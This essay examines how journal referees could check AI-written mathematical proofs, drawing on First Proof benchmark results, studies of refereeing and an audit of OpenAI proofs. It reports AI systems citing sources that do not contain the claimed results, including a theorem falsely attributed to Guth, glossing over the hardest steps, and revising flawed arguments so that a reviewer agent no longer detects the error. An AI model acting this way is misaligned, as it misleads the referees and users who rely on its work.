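The table also shows that a record transfers poorly from one harness to another. Three of the systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved nine, seven and four problems. A referee would therefore learn little from seeing "Written with GPT-6 Astra" on a submission. The prompt and settings may matter too. First Proof ran Astra at its maximum reasoning effort with the organizers' published prompt, and a submitter may have used neither.

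Records also go out of date quickly. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than they had in the previous batch, a few months earlier. Part of that gain could come from changes in the problems and grading rules, so *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the batches into one success rate. A mathematician builds a reputation over decades, but a developer can replace a model before anyone has learned where it tends to go wrong. The new version may well be better, but the referee has no record to judge it by.

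General reputation is an even worse guide. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that such models were about four months behind the leading closed ones across general benchmarks. But in First Proof's test, every answer from the system built on Kimi K3 contained major errors, and reviewers judged the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. A referee who inferred the system's mathematical ability from the general standing of open-weight models would have trusted it far too much. Referees avoid a similar mistake with human authors by trusting them only in their own fields.

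When a submitter cites an AI system's record, it also matters who did the grading, because the system may have graded itself. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, report that their harness, Ansatz, fully solved nine of ten problems in each of two First Proof batches. The score is similar to ProofCouncil's, but the judge was an AI verifier inside the harness, and Ansatz could continue its searches over further sessions. Jiang and colleagues say that these outcomes differ from validation by experts.

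Finally, journals receive the proofs that submitters choose to send, so *p* depends on the submitter as well as the model. A careful submitter who discards doubtful proofs can raise *p* well above the benchmark figure, which measures the model's average output. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten problems cost $36, so a submitter can easily try many times and keep the most convincing attempt. Whether that raises *p* depends on how the submitter chooses, because the most convincing proof may be wrong.

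The number theorist Daniel Litt described this danger after First Proof's first round, telling Scientific American that the models had together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to the magazine's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the models often overstated a known result they cited or made the crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Such errors lower *d* as well as *p* because they are where a reader is least likely to look. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the third batch does not show whether the remaining ones are easier to find.

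### Declining to answer

Mathematicians earn trust partly by withholding arguments that don't work. An author with a good record has usually abandoned many that journals never saw. A model that answers every question doesn't withhold its failed arguments. First Proof penalized wrong proofs, which gave the five systems an incentive to leave doubtful problems blank.

One system, Siege, declined to submit proofs for problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10, as Jiang and colleagues report. It got three of the other five right, so the relevant rate for judging a proof it submitted is 0.6. If it had answered all ten problems and got those five wrong, the rate would have been 0.3. With *d* = 0.5, the probability that an accepted proof is correct would be 0.75 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. Declining would also have spared the referees five wrong proofs.

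Still, two of the five answers Siege gave failed, so skipping the other problems did not make its answers reliable. ProofCouncil answered all ten and was right more often. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, so AI could solve the five that Siege skipped, though Siege itself may not have been able to.

The scoring rule itself encourages only modest caution. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. A system that is right with probability *q* can expect *q* − (1 − *q*) points from answering and zero from declining, so it should answer whenever *q* is above one half. If a wrong proof loses *w* points instead, the threshold is

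*w* / (1 + *w*).

The penalty would have to be 19 points to make a system hold back until it is 95 percent sure. Most people will read the results as a ranking by the number of problems solved, and in that ranking a system gains nothing by declining a problem.

A system could earn some trust this way if it answered several hundred problems and declined others, and experts found that its answers were nearly always right. The problems would need to vary in difficulty, since a system can look reliable by attempting only easy ones. The record would apply only to the system run with the same threshold for answering, so it would not cover a proof from a submitter who reran the system until it produced one or told it never to decline.

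### Refereeing without the author's name

Some mathematics journals already referee papers without relying on the author's reputation. Since 2022, the American Mathematical Society (AMS) has used double-anonymous refereeing, in which the referee and the author do not know each other's names, at its *Proceedings* and *Representation Theory*. AMS committee papers from 2018 describe an earlier five-year trial at the *Proceedings* in the mid-1970s that caused a lot of controversy, and Greiffenhagen reports that some opponents thought it would make refereeing impossible.

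The society tried again for the sake of fairness. It wrote in its announcement, which Baez (2022) shared on an online forum in *double-anonymous peer review*, that a list of authors and affiliations should not dominate a referee's first impression of a paper. Referees may also be less able to guess the author than opponents usually claim. In a guest post on the blog inclusion/exclusion (2022), editors of the journal *La Matematica* pointed out that most mathematicians can't keep up with everything on arXiv, and that referees who think they recognize an author are quite often wrong.

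So refereeing without names is possible, but it can let more wrong papers through for the same amount of work, as another invented example shows. Suppose 500 papers come from established authors, who are right 98 percent of the time, and 500 from newcomers, who are right 80 percent of the time. Then 10 of the established authors' papers are wrong, and 100 of the newcomers'. A referee who doesn't know which papers are which reads them all equally closely, and with *d* = 0.5 misses 55 wrong ones. If the referee sees the names and moves effort from the established authors to the newcomers, so that *d* is 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second, only 28 wrong papers get through. The total work is the same, assuming *d* rises in proportion to effort.

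Anonymity therefore doubles the number of missed errors in this example. But fewer errors survive because of an author's reputation, since the referee misses five wrong papers by established authors instead of eight. Voevodsky's lemma was an error of this kind, and a theory depended on it. If errors by well-known authors do more damage because more people build on their work, hiding the names may be worthwhile even if referees miss somewhat more errors overall.

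There is little evidence on how large these effects are. The AMS's *Committee on Publications (CPub) 2020 Annual Meeting Summary Report* (2020) records that its subcommittee found no study with data from mathematics, and the committee unanimously recommended the change anyway. Experiments in other fields have given mixed results. Andrew Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers for a computer science conference favored famous authors and institutions when they could see the names. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal and found no significant difference in acceptance rates for authors from the highest- and lowest-ranked institutions. Both experiments looked at who gets accepted, not how many errors referees catch.

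The AMS's experience also comes from favorable conditions. The *Proceedings* takes papers of at most 15 printed pages, according to the AMS, so a referee can realistically read the whole proof. More importantly, a referee who may not know who wrote the paper can still assume that it was probably a trained mathematician who believed the result. That assumption justifies a fairly high *p* even without a name. If a fifth of the submissions were AI-written proofs with *p* = 0.5, and the rest had *p* = 0.95, the average would fall to 0.86. With *d* = 0.5, about one accepted paper in 13 would be wrong, compared with one in 39 before. To compensate, a referee who could not tell the two kinds apart would have to read every paper more closely, including those by human authors.

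A journal can avoid this while keeping the submitter anonymous. The editor knows who sent the paper and can tell the referee only which system wrote the proof and whether anyone has checked it.

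## Checking plausibility and key steps

A referee with a day or two for a paper has to choose which steps to read closely. Referees use their experience to pick the steps where they expect errors, so how many wrong papers they catch depends on how often the errors are in those steps.

### How referees choose what to read

When Greiffenhagen asked mathematicians how they check a paper, many began by saying that they don't read it line by line. One of them first looks for the main steps of the argument and how they fit together. This reader never checks the steps that look doable with known techniques, because "I could do them if I wanted", but spends a long time on steps where they have no idea how to proceed, trying to locate what is new.

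Experts often know where the hard steps will be before they open a paper, because a well-known problem usually has a bottleneck they have already thought about. One interviewee, given a 70-page paper on such a problem, would turn straight to page 37, where the decisive argument had to be. Another had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and simply believed the second because it was plausible.

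Referees also slow down at anything that looks wrong, such as a small lemma that doesn't fit what they know about the field or a theorem that seems too strong for the methods used to prove it. They often can't name the mistake at first, but they know where to start looking.

Andersen's *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020) drew on interviews with seven mathematicians about their refereeing. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, the mathematicians compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and read closely mainly when something surprised them or looked suspicious.

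Larger samples show more variety. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and identified three strategies for reading a published proof. A reader can rely on the authority of others who have read it, go through it line by line, or read it in modules, treating it as a few large blocks. Their follow-up of the same title (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at top American departments. The 54 who answered questions about refereeing disagreed about whether to check every detail and whether to trust certain authors. So key-step reading is common, but some referees check more than the key steps.

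People may describe their own reading inaccurately. In the survey, 92 percent agreed that they often skim a proof in a respected journal for its main ideas before reading it properly (Inglis and Alcock, 2018). Inglis and Alcock had earlier tracked mathematicians' eyes as they judged short arguments, and critics disputed whether such an experiment could show much about skimming. Inglis and Alcock concede that the arguments were much shorter than research proofs because they had to be simple enough for first-year undergraduates. The experiment does support another part of the interviewees' account, since experts apparently put extra work into the places where a reason is missing. The mathematicians' eyes jumped back and forth between parts of the text more than the students' did, especially where the argument left a justification unstated, according to a blog post from Oxford University Press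 (2016).

Whether a step looks doable also depends on who seems to have written it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) gave nine mathematicians six arguments and told them that the writer was either a fellow mathematician or an undergraduate. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on the supposed writer. A likely reason is that readers assume a colleague left out a step deliberately, but a student left it out because they didn't know how to do it. Because an AI-written proof looks like a colleague's work, a referee may assume its missing steps were left out deliberately too.

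### What key-step reading assumes about errors

A referee who passes over a plausible step has judged only that somebody could carry it out, and assumes that the author did so correctly. With a human author this is usually reasonable, since a mathematician who can find the new idea on page 37 can probably manage a standard estimate on page 12. If the estimate does contain a slip, somebody can probably supply a correct version. But the assumption sometimes fails. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees pointed out that mistakes have to be hidden somewhere the author cannot see them, and that could easily be a step the author found obvious.

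An invented example shows how much depends on where the errors are. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and each flawed proof has exactly one flaw. The referee reads 8 steps closely and notices a flaw there with probability 0.8. Let *h* be the share of flawed proofs whose flaw is in those 8 steps. Then the share of flawed proofs that the referee catches, which is the *d* of the previous section, is

*d* = 0.8 × *h*.

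If *h* is 62.5 percent, the referee catches half of the flawed proofs while reading a fifth of the steps. If the flaw is equally likely to be anywhere, *h* is 8/40, or 20 percent, and the referee catches 16 percent. To catch half in that case, the referee would have to read 25 of the 40 steps closely, about three times the work.

For AI-written proofs, *h* would be lower than for human ones if models make mistakes in routine passages where no competent person would, as Tanswell and Berg fear. It would be higher if models do routine work well but fail at the hard steps. The best public evidence on this comes from First Proof's second batch, in which referees explained what was wrong with the answers they rejected.

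### First Proof's second batch

First Proof's first round left the checking to volunteers on a public message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organizers found some answers nearly impossible to vet. In some cases they also could not tell how much of the work came from the AI and how much from the people guiding it. For the second round, they ran the systems themselves and recruited referees.

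In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians contributed the ten problems, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. An outside expert refereed each human proof first. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and none solved any of them.

Between May 28 and June 1, 2026, the organizers ran four systems on their own cloud servers. Each system had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help, and could write up to 12 pages per answer. Three were academic harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. The fourth was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with a short prompt that asked for a complete and rigorous proof.

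Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. The answers were labeled with random animal names so the referees did not know which system had written each one. Two or three referees judged each answer, giving the most weight to correctness, and the editors combined their reports into a single verdict. An answer passed if the verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions", and failed if it was major revisions or rejection. Minor revisions covered errors an expert could readily correct. The organizers told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

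| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The total is 39 answers because ProofCouncil produced none for problem 6 after repeated errors from OpenAI's servers. The organizers thought it would plausibly have earned a "flawless" on that problem, since ChatGPT, its main underlying model, did. Momus's row may also understate its ability, because its team reported a software fault that affected at least four of its calls.

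Of the 39 answers, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing answer. On two more problems, the best verdict was major revisions. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry.

The systems did best when a problem resembled something in the literature. Three of them solved problem 2, about a mathematical version of the paper Möbius band, by adapting a recent proof by Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from published work. Johannes Schmitt, of the ProofCouncil team, looked into the three failures and found that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, and in others they had the right overall approach but could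 not get through all the details.

### Where the flaws were

The referees repeatedly complained that the answers tended to treat routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the most difficult steps. Sometimes the only justification for a key claim was "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. Nikhil Srivastava, another of the organizers, told Moskowitz that the answers had an unusual "texture", with plenty of citations for the easy steps and less detail for the hard ones.

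ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 is a clear case. The problem was about matroids, structures that generalize linear independence. The task was to determine whether a symmetry of one structure extends to a larger structure containing it. The contributors, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, had written in advance that a system would have to determine that the answer was yes, construct the extended map, and verify that the map always produced an object of the right kind. They gave a sufficiently advanced system a 60 to 70 percent chance of managing the first two parts, but only a 40 to 50 percent chance of giving a clear and correct verification.

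All the referees rejected ChatGPT's answer, although they found it generally clear and readable. It covered easy material at length but had only one vague paragraph where it needed a substantial justification. That paragraph appealed to standard arguments that were not sufficient and cited several important books and papers that were irrelevant to the claim.

This flaw was where an expert would look. A referee looking for the step they wouldn't know how to do would have reached the vague paragraph and found almost nothing there. A sudden drop in detail makes some referees suspicious of human papers, and AI-written proofs can evidently show the same drop even when the prose stays fluent. If 90 percent of flawed AI-written proofs had their flaw among the 8 steps in the earlier example, the referee would catch 72 percent of them, more than the 50 percent assumed for human work.

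A citation can make a missing step look finished, and a busy referee normally accepts a plausible claim with a reference without checking it. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 presented a crucial claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a lot of time trying to work out how to prove it, and agreed that a proof would take substantial work.

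ChatGPT's answer to problem 5 contained a subtler error of this kind. The problem concerned a heat equation with random noise and asked whether the system it describes can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT claimed to have a complete proof that it cannot. The proof needed a certain property to hold for every starting state, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only for almost every starting state, allowing exceptions that have probability zero under one equilibrium. A second equilibrium could consist entirely of those exceptions, so the citation did not resolve the central difficulty. ChatGPT even called this property the "key point". The editors noted that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

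Of the 39 answers, 22 failed. According to the editors' summaries, at least six of these cited a source for a decisive claim that the source did not support. In the most blatant case, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to problem 4 and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper contains no such theorem. At least four of the other failures were openly partial solutions, and two were attempts to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

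A referee who finds the right step still has to open the cited source and compare its theorem with the version used in the proof. Suppose again that 90 percent of flawed proofs have their flaw in the 8 key steps, but that half of those flaws are in citations the referee takes on trust. The referee then catches only 36 percent of the flawed proofs, and would catch twice as many by looking up a handful of references.

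Comparing a claim with what is already known also worked well. The first page of Momus's answer to problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional rectangles, contained two false inequalities. A referee enlarged both rectangles by a factor *c* and saw that the left side of each inequality grew by *c*⁴ and the right side by *c*⁵, so the inequalities could not hold at every size. ChatGPT's answer to problem 3, on sums of random variables, contained a suspiciously strong lemma. Even a slightly weaker version would have implied a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was then open, so a specialist would question the lemma whoever had written it.

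Reading only the key steps would still miss some AI errors, such as those in the tedious calculations that Daniel Litt complained about. We also can't tell from the second batch how often an ordinary referee would catch the errors that these referees found. They knew the proofs were AI-written, they worked in twos and threes on answers of at most 12 pages, and some of their reports compare an answer with the contributor's own solution. A journal referee usually works alone on a longer paper and has no correct proof to compare it with. The second batch's referees may also have missed some errors, in which case the known errors partly reflect what experts are good at finding.

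### Correct proofs with no visible skeleton

Referees have to find the key steps before they can concentrate on them. Human authors usually help by explaining the strategy in the introduction and pointing out what is new. In the second batch, even some correct answers lacked this help.

All three referees rated ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 essentially flawless and were impressed by its new approach. Its main technical ingredient was its first lemma, but the referees noted that the text should have explained the lemma's importance before proving it. In ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, all the technical details were correct, but one referee called the description of the overall strategy "at best misleading". A referee who relied on that description for the proof's outline would have looked for the wrong key steps.

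The UCLA and OpenAI systems both earned a "flawless" rating on problem 6, which is about lattices built from trees. One referee found the UCLA answer quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. Another found the same proof fairly routine to check, but not very helpful for understanding why the result was true. ChatGPT's answer followed the same general strategy as the human proof, but with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out", in one referee's words.

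Missing citations cause a similar problem. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 9 described some results as standard when they came from recent papers. The bibliography listed the right papers, but the text did not cite them where it used their results. This made the proof harder to check, because without those citations a referee has to work out which steps are new and which are borrowed.

A referee who can't find a proof's main structure has to read closer to line by line, which key-step reading was meant to avoid. According to Moskowitz, some of the correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician needed hours to decipher them. Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived First Proof with Rachel Ward, considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the batch's main findings. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless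 task" (*AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). Key-step reading can therefore still catch errors in AI-written proofs, but it loses much of its speed.

### Fluent writing as a sign of competence

Referees also use the writing itself as evidence. Writing out routine steps correctly takes a person time and knowledge, so an author who does it throughout a paper is probably competent and has probably gone over the argument several times. The referee of the 34-page paper reasoned roughly this way, believing the second part because the first was excellent.

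The same reasoning would have failed for Momus's answer to problem 6. The answer set out relevant definitions and preliminary calculations, divided the proof into cases and solved an easy one. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where an unjustified claim replaced the hard part. The writing was confusing, but a more readable version would have been more dangerous, because the correct opening would have led referees to trust the unjustified claim. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was close to such a version.

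In *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, Riehl worries about this as the editor of a journal in a field of long, technical papers. She thinks that much of the mathematical text from the top reasoning models is pretty good, but that "all of it looks good". Her talk included a clearly written AI argument that reached a false conclusion through a subtle error, which she described as the sort of optimistic mistake that human mathematicians often make. One example can't show how common such errors are, but if many AI errors are like this one, a referee's sense of where people go wrong remains useful, even though the quality of the prose no longer helps.

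The second batch offers some evidence on how writing quality relates to correctness, though it comes from a few dozen answers and mostly from referees' short remarks. On problem 7, referees praised two answers as close to a mathematician's writing, and both were flawless. ChatGPT's answer to problem 1 passed and had the best exposition of the four, perhaps slightly better than typical human work. But its clear answer to problem 8 failed, and referees complained about the writing in both flawless answers to problem 6.

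Garbled writing was a better sign of a failing answer than awkward wording was. Momus's answer to problem 8 had sentences that the referees could not parse, and its answer to problem 9 involved evaluating a "ring at a vector space", which makes no sense. The referees rejected both. Referees also disliked Momus's claim on problem 7 that something "structurally mandates" an inequality, but that answer was good enough to pass.

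In the third batch, referees scored correctness and exposition separately. First Proof reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's ten answers received negative average scores for exposition. Since nine of the ten were correct, at least two correct proofs must have received negative exposition scores. A referee who distrusted AI-written proofs because of poor exposition would therefore have distrusted some correct ones.

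Careful routine passages in an AI-written proof show only that the system can handle routine passages. A referee can infer more from them when the author is human, because the same person did the hard steps and would have been embarrassed to leave one out. For an AI-written proof, it makes more sense to check the shortest justifications and the most convenient citations first, and not to trust them more because the pages of algebra around them are correct.

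This advice may not stay useful for long. First Proof publishes its referee reports, and developers can use them to train models to write out the hard steps at greater length. If those steps were still wrong, referees could no longer use a drop in detail to decide where to look. But they would at least have a definite argument to check, which they did not have when ChatGPT appealed to standard arguments.

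## Gaps in a proof and questions to the author

A referee who finds a vague paragraph at the hard part of a proof often can't tell whether the author left out something easy or never had an argument there. Referees usually ask the author, who can send the missing argument or admit that there isn't one. The referees in First Proof's second batch had nobody to ask, so they had to try to prove ProofCouncil's unsupported claim on problem 8 themselves.

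### When a gap is acceptable

A gap is surprisingly hard to define. Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, tests three definitions based on formal derivations, in which every step applies an explicit rule of logic. If a gap is any step for which the author has not written out such a derivation, then nearly every published proof is full of gaps, including proofs that mathematicians regard as complete.

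If a gap is instead a step for which no derivation exists, someone could write down the basic axioms, state the prime number theorem on the next line, and leave no gap, because that theorem has a formal proof. Hamami's third definition counts a step as a gap if mathematicians can't routinely turn it into a derivation. He finds this too vague, because formalizing an ordinary proof was almost never routine when he wrote in 2014.

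The philosopher Don Fallis classifies gaps by what the author had in mind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* describes his three kinds. An author leaves an inferential gap when the argument they have in mind is not a proof. They leave an enthymematic gap when they have a proof in mind but don't write all of it down. An untraversed gap is one the author has never directly checked.

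Fallis argues that gaps are not always a fault. He claims that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with a gap that nobody in the field has ever filled, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andersen's interviews with referees in support. Referees may even want more left out. One report in Greiffenhagen's collection asked for a shorter paper because one of its authors had already explained many of the methods elsewhere.

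On Hamami's account, a gap is enthymematic when the author knows and has verified the missing steps, and other mathematicians can easily reconstruct them from what everyone in the field knows. An AI-written proof can meet the second condition as well as a human one can, and if any specialist could fill in a missing step, it hardly matters whether a human or an AI left it out.

The first condition is more of a problem, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to have had the missing steps in mind, and a submitter who received the finished text may never have considered them. A referee who can't fill a gap in a human-written paper can at least suppose that the author can, but there may be nobody who can fill a gap in an AI-written proof.

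### What happens when a referee asks

One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees considered a gap the natural type of mistake in mathematics, "a spot where a miracle happens". The proof is clear before and after that spot, but the referee can't see how the author got from one part to the other. Referees often don't know how serious a gap is, and some say so in their reports. One referee asked for the argument for a single theorem and warned that one of the paper's main results would not hold if that argument failed.

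Usually a fuller explanation from the author settles a referee's question, and sometimes nothing was wrong with the step. In a second report, one referee could no longer say why they had objected to a proof that now looked straightforward. At other times the question leads the author to find something they had overlooked. Fixing it may mean changing other parts of the paper, which the referee then has to check again. Editors limit how long this goes on, and one told an interviewee that after three failed attempts "the author's out".

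A few disputes never end because the author remains convinced and the referee has doubts but can't point to a definite error. One interviewee spent several weeks on a paper with a colleague, and they did not believe the result but could not find the mistake. An editor asked several experts for quick opinions on a paper and got no replies, then learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but had not found a mistake either.

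The best-known case of a referee's question exposing a serious gap involves Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles announced his proof in June 1993 and submitted a 200-page manuscript to *Inventiones Mathematicae*. Nautilus' *How Math's Most Famous Proof Nearly Broke* reports that the editor divided it among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, was Wiles's colleague at Princeton. Katz and the French mathematician Luc Illusie spent two months checking every step of Katz's part. Whenever they could not follow the reasoning, Katz emailed Wiles, who sent back a fix.

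This worked until late August, when Katz asked about a step that Wiles could not justify, which turned out to be a fundamental flaw. Greiffenhagen, drawing on Simon Singh's book about the theorem, notes that Katz had missed the problem when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof earlier. It came to light because Katz would not pass over a step he didn't understand.

The repair took more than a year. *New York Times* headlines collected in UC Irvine's *The Saga of Andrew Wiles 1988-1995* show that the gap was still open in June 1994, and that by January 1995 the newspaper was explaining how it had been closed. Wiles had found the solution in September 1994, while working with his former student Richard Taylor, using an approach he had tried and abandoned about three years earlier.

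Few papers get six referees or two months of line-by-line reading. But the case shows why it helps when the author has spent years on the problem. Wiles could answer most of Katz's questions quickly, and when he couldn't answer one, his knowledge of what had failed before helped him repair the proof.

### Minor revisions need somebody to make them

Referees also rely on the author when they recommend minor revisions. One referee in Greiffenhagen's collection attached a list of typos and trivial mistakes and said there was no need to see the paper again. This referee trusted the author to correct them without introducing new errors.

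First Proof turned this kind of trust into an explicit test. In the second batch, if referees were unsure how to classify an error, Abouzaid and colleagues told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge correcting it. If the referee was so confident in that mathematician that there would be "no need to review their correction", the answer needed minor revisions and passed. Otherwise it needed major revisions and failed.

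This is a sensible rule for a benchmark, since the aim was to measure how close each answer came to a proof and nobody had to make the corrections. At a journal, the submitter has to make them, and one who lacks the relevant knowledge would presumably hand the referee's list to the model. The referee would then have to read the model's revisions. An error that counts as minor when a specialist submits the paper can therefore require another round of refereeing when the submitter can't judge the correction.

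Only five of the 17 passing answers were essentially flawless, so a journal would have asked somebody to revise most of them, though in some cases perhaps only the writing or citations.

In another respect the test was harder on the AI systems than a journal would be, because they received no referee's report. Some of the problems' contributors revised their own proofs after a referee had read them. With a second attempt, the AI systems might have repaired some of the 22 answers that failed.

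### Putting the question to the model

The obvious way to resolve a gap in an AI-written proof is to ask the model that wrote it. The model is available at any hour, usually replies within minutes, and will answer a tenth question as readily as the first. Human authors can be slow or defensive, and some may have died before anyone finds the gap. The referee can also check a justification for the missing step on its mathematical merits, whoever wrote it. If the justification is correct, it closes the gap, even if the model did not have that argument when it wrote the proof.

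A referee uses an author's answers to judge both the steps they asked about and the other steps the author omitted. If the author answers three questions with arguments they had already worked out, the referee has good reason to think that the author works out steps before omitting them. That makes the other omitted steps more credible.

A model's answers to a referee's questions are weaker evidence than a human author's that the omitted steps were justified when the proof was written. Once a run has ended, the model normally has access to nothing from it except the text that somebody supplies. A submitter who pastes in the paper and the referee's question is in effect asking another reader, though possibly a very capable one. The answer may be a new argument for the required conclusion, unrelated to why the step was in the proof. Three correct answers still suggest that the paper's claims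 tend to be true, but they don't show that the model had justified the other omitted steps when it wrote them.

Human authors also sometimes forget how they proved a step and work it out again, and some of Wiles's replies to Katz were fixes to the argument. Human authors differ from AI in degree, since they usually remember at least which steps they worried about.

A log of the model's reasoning would help a referee check whether an omitted step was worked out or merely stated. First Proof required each system in the second batch to log its reasoning, input and output, and promised to publish the logs. But such a log is also model output, and it may not contain everything that led the model to choose a step.

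When a harness has many parts, it may not even be clear which part to ask. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which several agents share the work. (An agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps, using tools.) A coordinating agent delegates tasks and writes up the results, and reviewer agents criticize the drafts. In one project, the system first tried to disprove a statement about finite groups. A reviewer agent then came up with a method for proving it, and the coordinating agent switched to writing up a proof. The agent that wrote the proof was therefore not the source of its main idea.

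The system does record some of this history. Margin notes in its reports link claims to their origins, such as a user's suggestion or a published paper, and the system keeps its failed attempts. These records could save a referee some questions. They also give a submitter who knows enough to use them something like Wiles's memory of dead ends.

### How well models repair proofs

The project on finite groups is also an example of a successful repair. A presentation describes a group by a list of generators and the relations they satisfy. The project concerned the open question of whether every finite group has a finite presentation from which removing any one relation gives an infinite group. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the question to the AI co-mathematician, which produced an argument and then marked it incorrect because a reviewer agent had found a flaw.

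Lackenby read the draft anyway and found "a really, really clever proof strategy" in it. When he read the reviewer agent's criticism, he realized he knew how to fill the gap. He explained the correction, and the system wrote a complete and correct proof that the answer to the question was yes. Lackenby then generalized the result and added examples. A final AI review found two minor problems, which he fixed.

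The system found the gap in its own proof, but a human specialist filled it. A submitter who knew little group theory would have been left with a clever draft and a correct objection to it. Lackenby thought the system worked best for users who knew the area.

Models can also repair arguments without such help. In one combinatorics problem from Google DeepMind's internal tests, reviewer agents pointed out several logical errors, and the system eventually corrected them and reached the right answer. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems, the system solved 48 percent, compared with 19 percent for the underlying model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rounds of review probably contributed to the improvement, but the system also used more computation and had better tools. The benchmark grades final answers, so a right answer could come from a proof with gaps.

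Zheng and colleagues report two ways revision goes wrong. When an agent can't fix a flawed argument but has to satisfy a reviewer agent, its revisions sometimes leave an error that the reviewer can no longer detect. Zheng and colleagues call this relatively rare and say such arguments can be tricky for humans to untangle too. In other cases the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with every round. Users have learned to recognize this "death spiral" and trust the output less when they see it.

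An undetected error is worse for a journal than an endless dispute, because the referee may accept the paper. Suppose that in each round a model truly repairs a flawed proof with probability *r*, and with probability *s* rewrites it so that the referee no longer sees the flaw. Otherwise the referee still sees the flaw and sends the paper back. Among the flawed proofs that eventually pass, the share that are still wrong is

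*s* / (*r* + *s*).

With *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, about 78 out of 100 flawed proofs pass within three rounds, and about 20 of those, or a quarter, are still wrong. Allowing only three rounds reduces the number of wrong papers that pass, but not their share of the repaired papers. These probabilities are made up, since Zheng and colleagues give no rates, and newer models may have a higher *r* and a lower *s*.

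Fewer papers pass with a hidden flaw if authors withdraw proofs they can't repair. A human author who understands the objection will often know when a revision has only moved the problem elsewhere. As a partial equivalent, the AI co-mathematician can mark work as unfinished and warn the user when a draft can't pass its internal review. This protects a referee only if the submitter takes the warning seriously.

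### An audit of OpenAI's ten results

After OpenAI released ten results in August 2026, reviewers examined the long AI-written proofs outside a journal. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of the individual results, each of which has its own chapter in OpenAI's manuscript. Mikołaj Sienicki is at the Polish-Japanese Academy of Information Technology. Krzysztof Sienicki gives his affiliation as a chair of theoretical physics at Naturally Intelligent Systems, which also published the project's assessment form.

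The people who wrote up the audit also organized the project, contributed to the assessments they were summarizing, and used generative AI to help write and check their article, so they are not independent judges. The contributors they thank were mostly mathematicians, some of whom wished to remain unnamed. The 18 assessments do not represent 18 independent reviewers, and three of the ten chapters have only one assessment. The audit is therefore more useful as a record of specific objections than as a certificate that the proofs are correct.

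Sienicki and Sienicki sort the objections into four outcomes:

- A confirmed mathematical error is a false statement or invalid step that the reviewer can demonstrate.
- An unresolved proof gap is a necessary step without enough justification for anyone else to verify it.
- An expository omission is a missing derivation that a reader can recover without changing the claim.
- "Verification incomplete" means that the reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way.

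No confirmed error is reported in any of the main results. In Chapter 10, the manuscript describes an optimization in one lemma as "direct" without showing the steps. This looks like an ordinary gap in the exposition, of the kind that human authors often leave.

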